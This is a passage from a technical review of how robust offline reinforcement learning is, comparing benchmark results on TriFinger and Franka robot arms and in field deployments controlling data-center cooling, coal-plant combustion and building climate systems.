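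Averages can also hide the effects of combining changes. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, ran each policy from 400 matched starting points, first with each of six changes alone and then with all six together. At the middle level of severity, there were 54 starting points from which OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under every individual change but failed under the combination. From another 55, it failed under at least one individual change but succeeded under the combination. These differences nearly cancel, so the average success rate moved by only a quarter of a percentage point, although 109 of the 400 outcomes changed.

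Randomness in the policy's choices can't explain this, because Sawada and Kasahara don't list OpenVLA-OFT among the stochastic policies. Chen and colleagues report averages, but they use the same evaluation seed in every condition, so they could probably compare matched episodes in the same way.

### Why the offline gains may be small

Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gain less than online ones because fixed datasets contain few examples of the tested disturbances and conservative updates may limit what a method can learn. Ayabe and colleagues add that conservatism may reinforce fragile actions. RobustRLlib doesn't test these explanations. Each task has only one offline dataset, so the effect of coverage can't be separated from the effect of the task. RobustRLlib also fixes the settings that control pessimism in IQL ($\tau = 0.7$) and TD3+BC (a weight of 2.5).

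The comparison with online methods is also uneven. PPO trained for 2 million steps, while the two ATLA methods built on it trained for about 5 million, following their original settings, so some of their gain over PPO may come from the extra training. DR-SAC's training range includes the mildest changes in the main tests on the running robots, whereas an offline method trains only on the physics in its dataset. ATLA-SA-PPO also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which lets it respond to a persistent disturbance, while the offline policies are all static.

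Training also varied among the offline methods. Nine of the twelve received a million updates, but RORL received 3 million and RAMBO 2 million on the running robots and the door task, and RFQI received 500,000 with larger batches. Chen and colleagues tested each method's final policy, except for RFQI, where they used the best policy found during training. They defend these differences as part of each method's original recipe. This is reasonable for comparing complete methods, but it makes it harder to tell which mechanism helped.

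Some methods also differ from the versions in earlier tests. RORL trained with smoothing boxes of 0.001 to 0.01, the sizes Yang and colleagues used for ordinary benchmarks; they used larger boxes against attacks. RORL and RAMBO also have an imitation term added to their policy training. RAMBO's adversarial updates have zero weight on Walker2d, so that test doesn't measure the effect of an adversarial model. ROMB leaves out ROMBRL's estimate of how the worst-case model will respond to a new policy.

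The choice of baselines is the main limitation in judging whether pessimism makes a policy more robust. All four standard offline methods are pessimistic, since SynthER trains its policy with IQL, so the offline paired gains measure what a robustness mechanism adds to a pessimistic learner, not what pessimism contributes. CQL was not included, and running it with several values of $\alpha$, on both medium and expert data, under the same 110 conditions would test both explanations that Chen and colleagues propose.

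## TriFinger and other tests on real robots

RobustRLlib runs entirely in simulation. A real robot adds soft contacts, vibration and wear that simulators model poorly, but testing on hardware doesn't necessarily test robustness. If the training data came from the same robot, that robot is the nominal environment. A good result then shows that a method works on hardware, but gives little evidence of how its policy would perform under changed physics. The TriFinger benchmark is mostly a test of this kind.

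### The TriFinger benchmark

Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) used a cluster of three-armed robots in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*. Each robot's arms surround a bowl-shaped arena that keeps a cube within reach. The policy sets the torque of nine joints 50 times a second. Cameras update the cube's position only 10 times a second, usually with a delay of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

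In the push task, the cube must end up within 2 centimeters of a target. In the lift task, the robot must be holding the cube in the air within 2 centimeters and 22 degrees of a target pose when the episode ends.

To collect data, Gürtler and colleagues trained expert policies with PPO in a simulator that varied friction and other properties between episodes. They tested policies from 20 training runs on the real robots and kept the best. They then ran the same policies on six real robots and in a second simulator, so each real dataset has a simulated counterpart. A push dataset covers 16 hours and a lift dataset 20 hours.

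Gürtler and colleagues tested cloning, CQL, IQL and two forms of weighted imitation, Critic Regularized Regression (CRR) and Advantage-Weighted Actor-Critic (AWAC). CRR and AWAC train a Q-function, then imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to the ones that seem better than average. The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained on expert data and tested in the system that produced the data. The "tuned" rows use settings chosen on a simulated lift dataset.

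| Task and system | Expert | Cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, simulated | 95 | 83 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 3 |
| Push, real | 92 | 74 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 54 |
| Lift, simulated | 87 | 64 | 80 | 75 | 47 | 0 |
| Lift, real | 66 | 27 | 57 | 24 | 29 | 0 |
| Lift, simulated, tuned | 87 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 1 |
| Lift, real, tuned | 66 | 28 | 54 | 31 | 48 | 0 |

Gürtler and colleagues conclude that learned policies fall further short of the expert on real robots than in simulation. In the push task, this is true of every method except CQL. AWAC, for example, was 3 points behind the expert in simulation and 12 points behind on the real robots. In the lift task with tuned settings, AWAC's shortfall grew from 3 points to 35, and CRR's grew from 3 to 12.

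Tuning was done in simulation, where it would help most, so it may explain part of the difference in the tuned lift results. With the original settings, CRR trailed the expert by 7 points in simulation and 9 on hardware, while IQL trailed by slightly less on hardware than in simulation. With either set of settings, AWAC and cloning fell much further behind the expert on hardware than in simulation.

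The expert's own drop from 87% to 66% in the lift task is better evidence about changed physics, because the expert trained only in simulation. CQL failed almost completely in simulation too, so its results don't show any particular weakness on hardware.

In the lift task, CRR, AWAC and IQL policies trained with tuned settings on half of the real expert data succeeded 37%, 36% and 30% of the time. When Gürtler and colleagues added an equal amount of data from a weaker, noisier policy, the rates fell to 29%, 12% and 15%. Adding medium data to expert data made policies more robust in the actuator-fault tests, but the TriFinger results show that broader data can also lower success rates when the robot hasn't changed.

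### Noise, delay and differences between robots

To find the cause of the larger shortfall on hardware, Gürtler and colleagues measured the noise in the real robots' observations and actions, then recorded simulated lift datasets with up to twice that noise. The success rates of the expert, CRR and AWAC fell only slowly as the noise grew. Behavioral cloning and IQL did better with some noise than with none, perhaps because a deterministic simulator produces very narrow data.

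The experiment shows that noise doesn't explain the shortfall. Each policy was trained and tested at the same noise level, so the effect of a sensor becoming noisier after training was not tested. Delays were not varied separately, but the simulator already included them, so they could not explain the shortfall either.

The policies trained on real expert data were also tested on a robot that had not contributed any data. CRR succeeded 91% of the time in the push task and 64% in the lift task, slightly more than on the other robots. The remaining methods also performed about as well as they had on those robots. This is the benchmark's only change of hardware, and it is small because the robots share a design and the data already came from six of them.

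After ruling out other causes, Gürtler and colleagues suspect the complex contacts between the fingers and cube and the bending of the soft fingertips and limbs, but they did not test this directly.

### The Real Robot Challenge 2022

*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition held on the same cluster. Teams had to learn the push and lift tasks from four real datasets. Each task had an expert dataset and a mixed one, half of which came from the weaker policy. Teams could train on only one dataset at a time and could not add other data or hand-written behavior. They could filter the data by its content, but not by its position in the file.

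Teams could submit policies to the real robots and receive a score and a video, but no sensor data to train on. They submitted 1,660 jobs of about four minutes each, or roughly 110 hours of robot time. Teams therefore trained their policies offline but could use results from the real robots to choose among them.

The ranking used the average return over the four datasets. The table also gives success rates in percent and includes two methods from the earlier benchmark.

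| Entry | Average return | Push, expert | Push, mixed | Lift, expert | Lift, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-collecting policies | 751 | 92 | 51 | 66 | 40 |
| 1st: filtered cloning | 785 | 82 | 83 | 48 | 46 |
| 2nd: TD3+BC with smoothing | 703 | 80 | 71 | 28 | 13 |
| Joint 3rd: cloning with filtered cube readings | 655 | 80 | 69 | 40 | 11 |
| Joint 3rd: IQL | 640 | 79 | 59 | 25 | 3 |
| Benchmark: CRR | 714 | 87 | 84 | 54 | 29 |
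| Benchmark: plain cloning | 516 | 74 | 48 | 28 | 9 |

The winners, Qiang Wang and Robert McCarthy, used behavioral cloning on selected data from each mixed dataset, without a Q-function. To select the data, they took the highest-scoring part, assumed that most of it came from the expert, and trained a classifier to recognize similar data. They added the data that the classifier found, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until the selection stopped growing.

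Filtering alone can't explain the winners' results. In the earlier benchmark, plain cloning trained on only the expert half of the mixed lift data succeeded 25% of the time, compared with the winners' 46%. The winners also beat plain cloning by 20 points on the expert lift data, which needed no filtering. They had enlarged the data by rotating it, since the three fingers are arranged symmetrically. A similar use of symmetry helped Weltevrede and colleagues' simulated arm. The winners also adjusted their training to account for slight differences in size and friction between real fingers.

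Filtered imitation clearly won on return, but its average success rate over the four datasets was 65%, close to CRR's 64%, and CRR had the higher rate on three of the four. To cope with sensor noise, the second-placed team added a term much like RORL's policy smoothing to TD3+BC, but the competition didn't compare policies with and without it.

The data again came from the cluster where the organizers tested the policies, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method would still work with a worn motor.

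### Imitation and offline learning on a robot arm

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, compared behavior cloning with three offline reinforcement learning methods on a Franka arm with a gripper. They argued that nobody would run a half-trained policy on an expensive robot, so they collected about 3,000 mostly successful runs with a hand-written controller. The training data came from the same setup as the tests.

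The arm had to reach a position, slide a heavy glass lid, lift it, or pick it up and place it. Each trial's score is the highest reward reached. The table gives the average score over 12 trials for the best of four ways of representing states and actions.

| Task | Cloning | MOReL | AWAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Slide | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Lift | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
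| Pick and place | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

IQL did best at sliding and lifting, cloning did best at picking and placing, and all four methods were about equal at reaching.

The offline methods depended much more on how the policy expressed its commands. In 6 of their 48 combinations of method, task and representation, the arm crashed violently. In all six, the policy commanded absolute joint positions rather than changes from the current position, which limit how far one bad command can move the arm. The arm never crashed with cloning. The offline methods' pessimism was therefore not enough to keep the robot safe, even though the data came from the same robot.

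Zhou and colleagues also tested situations that the data did not cover. They removed the sliding runs that started in the middle of the table, retrained the policies and tested them from there. Cloning's score fell from 0.79 to 0.76, while none of the offline methods got worse. In another test, they moved the goal along a curve, although it had always been still in the data. Cloning got stuck on the circle, square and figure 8, while the offline methods largely followed the curves. These results favor offline learning over imitation in unfamiliar states, but the arm, lid and table were the same throughout.

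Data from other tasks sometimes helped too. IQL scored 0.84 at picking and placing when trained on sliding and lifting data, compared with 0.60 when trained on the task's own data. But it scored only 0.26 at lifting when trained on sliding data alone.

### Robot foundation models

Recent work applies offline learning to much larger models that control many robots from camera images and written instructions. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pretrained such a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many different robots. A value network learned to predict how many steps remained until a task succeeded. The policy learned from all the recorded actions, each with a text label that was "positive" if the action had led to better progress than expected. At deployment, the policy receives the "positive" label to prompt it to choose the better kind of action.

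For each task, Amin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations. They report that this worked better than the same fine-tuning without the offline reinforcement learning stage. Next, they let the robot practice, with occasional human corrections, and trained the model on the results. On some of the hardest tasks, the full procedure more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

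These are demanding tests of reliability, but the final policies are not purely offline. Although the pretraining data came from many robots, the last stages of training used data from the two-armed setup used in the tests. Testing in a new home changed the scene and the clothes more than the robot's physics.

In *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained similar models without any new trials and disturbed the robot mid-task, for example by forcing its gripper open. Their policies recovered better than ones trained by imitation, but the benchmarks were simulated.

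### Does staying within known behavior help a policy transfer?

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) tested this question with a real change of physics in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. They trained a base policy on demonstrations from a Franka arm with a four-fingered hand, improved it by trial and error in a simulator, and then moved it from the simulator to the same physical arm. The method isn't purely offline, since it collects new data in simulation. Like H2O in the wheel-legged robot trials, it combines real data with an imperfect simulator.

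A policy that practices freely may exploit the simulator's errors. The usual remedy is to keep it close to the base policy's distribution of actions:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi;P_{\text{sim}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}})<\epsilon.$$

Yu, Huey and colleagues restrict only the set of possible actions, called the support:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi;P_{\text{sim}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{supp}(\pi)\subseteq\text{supp}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

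Suppose the delivery robot's base policy chooses speed 1 90% of the time and speed 2 10% of the time. A tight limit on the distribution keeps the learned policy near that mixture. A support constraint lets the learned policy choose speed 2 every time, but never speed 3.

The SCORE method applies the constraint through the design of the base policy, a network that turns random noise $z$ into an action $a=\pi_{\text{base}}(o,z)$. SCORE freezes this network and trains a second one to choose $z$. The stricter version, SCORE-DSRL, can output only actions that the base policy could produce. The main version also adds a small correction to each action, which loosens the constraint slightly.

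The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over eight tasks, including pinching a cube, screwing in a light bulb and picking up a credit card.

| Method | Limit on the policy | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | no further training | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| FPO | none | 61.8 | 17.8 |
| RialTo | penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4 | 26.9 |
| Residual RL | small corrections to the base action | 68.3 | 59.5 |
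| SCORE-DSRL | base policy's possible actions | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| SCORE | possible actions plus small corrections | 76.2 | 89.9 |

A policy can score higher on the real robot than in simulation because the simulated tests used a wider range of conditions. Even so, further training without a constraint worsened performance on the real robot. In one task, FPO learned to strike the table hard and trap a ball in a way that worked only in simulation.

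Residual RL gives the cleanest comparison because it is SCORE without the network that chooses $z$, so choosing among the base policy's possible actions added about 30 points. The real-robot tests used only 8 to 24 trials per task, but a difference this large across eight tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

Yu, Huey and colleagues also varied the weight of RialTo's penalty in the cube task, where the base policy succeeded 30% of the time on the real robot. Training collapsed at a weight of 10, and the policy learned a dangerous strategy at 100. A weight of 10,000 gave RialTo its best success rate on the real robot, 60%, compared with 100% for SCORE. At 100,000, the policy kept the base policy's mistakes.

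This is one of the few experiments that vary how closely a policy must follow its data and then test it under different physics. Policies did worse when they were constrained too little or too much. However, the experiment covers only one task, and RialTo differs from SCORE in more than this constraint.

The data mattered as much as the constraint. Yu, Huey and colleagues trained two base policies for the cube task on the same number of demonstrations. One set contained only good grasps, while the other included misses and drops followed by recoveries. The base policies performed equally well, but after practice in simulation, the one trained only on good grasps succeeded 40% of the time and the other 100%. SCORE could strengthen recoveries only if the base policy could already make them. Similarly, practice with a carrot raised the success rate of a policy trained to grasp bottles from 22%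 to 67%, but a policy trained on cups never learned the necessary pinch.

A support constraint can't correct the simulator's errors about actions that appear in the data. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the simulator ranks policies correctly as long as they use only actions that are possible in reality. If the simulated ramp has too much grip, speed 2 may do better than speed 1 in simulation even though it is worse on the real ramp. The constraint doesn't prevent this mistake because both speeds are in the data.

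### Continued learning on the robot

A robot that can keep learning could correct such a mistake. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) used SAC to train policies in simulation for a Franka arm, a four-legged Go1 and a small race car. They used online learning throughout, so the study is only a contrast to the offline tests. All three policies did worse on the real machines. The arm often failed to grasp a cube, and the car overshot its parking spot.

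Ordinary fine-tuning could make the policies even worse. The Q-function had learned the effects of actions in the simulator, so its estimates could be wrong on the real robot even for familiar states and actions. These errors resembled the extrapolation error of offline learning, but the change in physics caused them.

As and colleagues stabilized training by continuing to train on earlier data and updating the policy only once for every 20 updates of the Q-function. After about ten minutes of training on the real robot, the arm grasped the cube almost every time. People still had to reset the robots between episodes and monitor their safety.

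## Data-center cooling and power-plant combustion in the field

Industrial plants run for months at a time, so parts wear, heat exchangers get dirty and the weather changes while a policy is in control. Xianyuan Zhan was the lead author on two projects that put offline-trained policies into such plants, one in a data center and the other in coal-fired power stations. Both report clear gains and safe operation. But neither measured how far conditions in the plant had drifted from those in the training data, so it is hard to tell how robust the policies were.

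### Cooling two server rooms

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that controlled cooling in two rooms of a commercial data center in China. Every five minutes, the policy sets the fan speed and chilled-water valve of each air-cooling unit, so a room with 11 units has 22 controls.

The logs cover 20 months in Room A (about 180,000 records) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000). Each is less than a fifth the size of a typical D4RL dataset, though the system is much larger. The logs also cover a narrow range of behavior, because PID controllers ran the units and operators rarely changed the settings.

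The reward is

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n\ln\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m\ln\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big),$$

where $f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit $m$, $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving it, and $T_n$ is a temperature in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers. Fan power grows with the cube of the speed, so slowing a fan by a fifth roughly halves its power. The temperature limit $\rho_T$ is 25 °C, but it is not a hard limit. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below it, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above, so the policy could in principle accept a warm aisle in return for slower fans.

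The physics enters through a learned model of the room. A graph network, which links each sensor to its neighbors and to nearby cooling units, condenses the state and action into vectors $z_s$ and $z_a$. One network, $f$, predicts the change in $z_s$ over the next step. Another, $g$, starts from the next state and predicts the change in reverse. Training penalizes any mismatch:

$$\ell=\big\|f(z_s,z_a)+g\big(z_s+f(z_s,z_a),\,z_a\big)\big\|^2.$$

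Zhan, Zhu and colleagues call this time-reversal symmetry. The loss only requires the two networks' predictions to be consistent at each step, so it applies even though heat doesn't flow back from cold air to hot servers.

The policy then maximizes

$$\lambda\,Q(z_s,z_\pi)-(\pi(s)-a)^2-\ell(z_s,z_\pi),$$

where $z_\pi$ is the vector for the policy's own action. This is TD3+BC with an added penalty for actions on which the two networks disagree. Both networks learned from the same logs, however, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong about a heat exchanger that has since become clogged.

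TD3+BC uses 2.5 for the constant that sets $\lambda$. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues tried values from 2.5 to 10 and found that a moderate increase, which makes the policy less conservative, could save more energy. They did not test how the increase affected robustness.

### The savings and their baseline

The main measure is the energy used by a room's cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by its servers.

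| Control | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | May 5 and 6, 6.5 and 7.5 hours | 4.42, 4.32 | 6.03, 6.04 |
| Policy, 4 units | May 7 to 9, daytime | 3.62 to 3.68 | 5.16 to 5.19 |
| Policy, 6 units | September 23 to 29 | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Policy, all units | 24 hours in November (A), 55 hours from October 30 (B) | 3.40 | 4.85 |

The May comparison matches the season and roughly matches the server load, and gives savings of 14% to 18%. The headline figure of 21% compares one day in November with a few hours in May. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues also compared the periods just before and after the policy took over all the units. The ratio again fell clearly while the load and the incoming water temperature were stable, so a change of season can't explain the whole effect.

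The longest comparison used four units in Room B, which ran under the policy for 14 days from June 17 and then under PID control for 14 days. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. Alternating the controllers would have guarded better against differences between the two periods.

These savings apply only to the air-cooling units. In Room A, the units used about 24 kilowatts and the servers about 550, so the policy saved less than 1% of the room's electricity. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider. The measure excludes the chillers and pumps that supply the water, but the pump speed and water temperature did not change noticeably.

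Controlling only part of a building can also exaggerate savings. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulate a heated building in which a new controller runs one of two zones. That zone's cost falls by $1.83, or 18%, but it draws heat from its neighbor, whose cost rises by $1.21, so the whole building saves only 1.5%. The data-center figures largely avoid this error because they appear to count every cooling unit in the room, including those still under PID control.

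### Limits around the cooling policy

The operator let the policy control four units, then six, then all of them. The system averaged the policy's five latest outputs and sent the resulting commands to the units without human approval. While the policy ran only some of the units, the others could compensate if it cooled too little. Full control removed that protection, but the two full-control runs in the table lasted only 24 and 55 hours.

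Zhan, Zhu and colleagues report no temperature violations in over 2,000 hours of operation between January and December 2024. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out occasional failures. If violations occurred at random at a rate of 13 a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of none occurring in 2,000 hours.

The system allows retraining every few months, but the paper doesn't report whether the team retrained the policy during the trials. The number of controlled units changed, so the 2,000 hours probably cover more than one trained policy.

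The team tested other methods on a small setup with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where failures mattered less. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter temperature limit of 22 °C. The new method never exceeded the limit. CQL saved energy but exceeded it, as did CCA, an online method trained on the same logs without any pessimism. CQL's pessimism was therefore not enough to prevent violations, even on the machine that had produced its training data.

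### DeepThermal's restrictive exploration

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier project, which adjusts how coal burns in a power station's boiler. The team used one or two years of records from each plant, covering more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. They left out very old data because the equipment had since changed and deteriorated.

DeepThermal first trains a recurrent network to simulate the plant, in linked stages for grinding the coal, burning it and making steam. The policy then learns from real records and simulated steps. A procedure called restrictive exploration decides how far to trust each simulated step:

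1. It adds small random noise to the simulator's input several times and measures how much the prediction varies. If the variance exceeds a threshold, it discards the step.
2. A second network, a variational autoencoder, estimates how common the state and action are in the records. If this density $p$ is above a threshold $l_p$, the step keeps its full reward.
3. If the density is lower, the reward becomes

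$$\hat r\ \leftarrow\ \frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,(l_p-p)}.$$

With $\kappa=5$, a density 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward. MOPO penalizes every simulated step according to its uncertainty, but DeepThermal leaves familiar steps unpenalized. The noise check may also protect somewhat against sensor errors, because it removes steps whose predicted outcome depends on exact readings. The check tests the learned simulator, so it can't detect changes in the boiler itself.

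A separate Q-function, $Q_c$, estimates future violations of the limits on pressure, temperature and power output. The policy maximizes $Q_r-\lambda(Q_c-l)$, where $Q_r$ is the value of efficiency and low emissions. The weight $\lambda$ rises during training while expected violations are above the allowed level $l$.

### An hour at each power station

Four Chinese power plants installed DeepThermal: Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Xinzhou Guangyu. Zhan, Xu and colleagues report tests at all four but give detailed results for two. They report gains in percentage points of combustion efficiency.

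| Plant | Output | Length of test | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 |

Zhan, Xu and colleagues estimate that even a gain of half a percentage point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

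The baseline was the plant's efficiency at the start of the same test, under its usual operators. Each test used a single load setting and lasted only an hour, so changes in load or season are unlikely to explain the improvement. But no test included a comparison hour in which the operators worked without advice. Efficiency fluctuates, so its highest value over an hour will usually be above its starting value even if nothing has improved. Other measurements suggest that the improvement was real. In the 200-megawatt test, for example, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 °C to 128.1 °C, so less heat was escaping.

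Human operators also made the changes to the boiler themselves. A screen showed them the policy's recommended settings, with red or yellow marking those furthest from the current ones. They could ignore bad advice, and the paper doesn't report how often they did. As in the data center, the plan was to retrain the policy every few months. The published tests are too short to show whether its advice got worse between updates.

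### Trials that met drift

DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran a better controlled comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials on the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use building. The reinforcement-learning controller and Trane's rule-based one ran on alternate days. The team dropped the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The reinforcement-learning controller saved 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

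Unlike SAC-N's standard policy, this controller used disagreement among ensemble members while it ran. It usually chose the action with the best energy forecast after penalizing disagreement, and it discarded actions that might break a limit. The building's own control system also checked each command and could change it.

The researchers recorded several kinds of drift. Temperature sensors slowly lost their calibration, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as dirt and scale build up, and recover after cleaning. Engineers also changed the software that carried out the commands. The controller learned to correct for some miscalibrated sensors, but the team retrained it every day on all the data so far, so the results are stronger evidence for continued learning than for the robustness of a fixed policy. Luo and colleagues could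 not test which parts of their system helped, partly because conditions kept changing.

In the original logs, the rule-based controller had repeated many of the same actions, so a network trained on this data often predicted energy use from the state alone. Its predictions fitted the logs well but were useless for choosing an action. The team discovered this by checking whether the predictions responded sensibly to each control.

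In an occupied house, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, trained a controller to imitate the existing thermostat from logged data, then let it update itself daily for a month. It reduced the heat pump's energy use by 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). Much of this reduction came from keeping the house cooler, and after adjusting for indoor temperature it was 8.0%.

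The occupants reported discomfort three times, once on the second day. Communication or measurement failures stopped the controller five times, for about seven days in total. The controller's model also incorrectly learned that sunlight cooled the house. A fixed rule kept the thermostat from going below 17 °C regardless of the policy's output.

Mulayim and colleagues warn that updating can cause errors. If a command is lost on the way to the thermostat but the log records it as executed, the controller learns from an action that never happened. Ayabe and colleagues' altered datasets had the same fault.

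### Other industries

The longest reported run is at a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a policy controlled two valves on a distillation tower for 35 days in 2022 without a manual takeover. It has since been in routine use for more than four years. In the first year it handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in the raw material, while using about 40% less steam than manual control.

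This is much more natural variation than was reported for the other trials, but the article appeared in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, which developed the system with ENEOS. The policy also learned in a simulator built from plant data, so the result is only indirect evidence about offline methods. Operators reviewed its advice for six months before it took control, and fixed limits, alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active afterward. The article doesn't say how often these safeguards were triggered or whether engineers updated the policy.

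Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) also describes a policy trained in a simulator. The policy reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in one pilot region. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes an example closer to offline learning, a controller for an industrial distillation column that learned from operating records with Cal-QL, a variant of CQL. The controller then continued learning online, so its performance in use doesn't isolate the effect of the offline training.

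### From energy savings to robustness

A steady percentage saving can hide a policy's sensitivity to drift, because the baseline deteriorates too. Suppose a policy uses 20 kilowatts where the old controller uses 25. After the heat exchangers clog, the policy uses 24 and the old controller uses 30. The saving is 20% both times, although the policy now needs a fifth more power.

The surrounding controls make the policy's failures harder to see because they change its command $a_t$ into a safer executed action $\tilde a_t$. The trial therefore tests the policy and its safeguards together. A plant operator needs to know how the combination performs, but the same policy might fail in a plant with weaker safeguards. A record of every intervention would help to separate the policy's performance from the effect of the safeguards.

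A stronger trial would alternate a fixed copy of the policy with a retrained copy and the old controller for a year, while engineers logged sensor calibration, cleaning and repairs. How far the fixed copy fell behind the retrained one after a logged change would measure its sensitivity to that change. Running fixed copies with different values of $\lambda$ would also test whether pessimism helped. A cheaper first version could use NeoRL-2's simulated industrial tasks and introduce the changes deliberately.

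The published record probably favors successes, because it omits controllers that operators switched off without publishing the results. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling trials and judged that 71% of the demonstrations used methods that may give unreliable estimates. Only 13 papers reported the costs of installing, running and maintaining the controller or discussed the related difficulties. Operators also choose which equipment a policy may control and when, and they are unlikely to risk a test during a heat wave or just before a repair, when a lack of robustness would be most likely to show.
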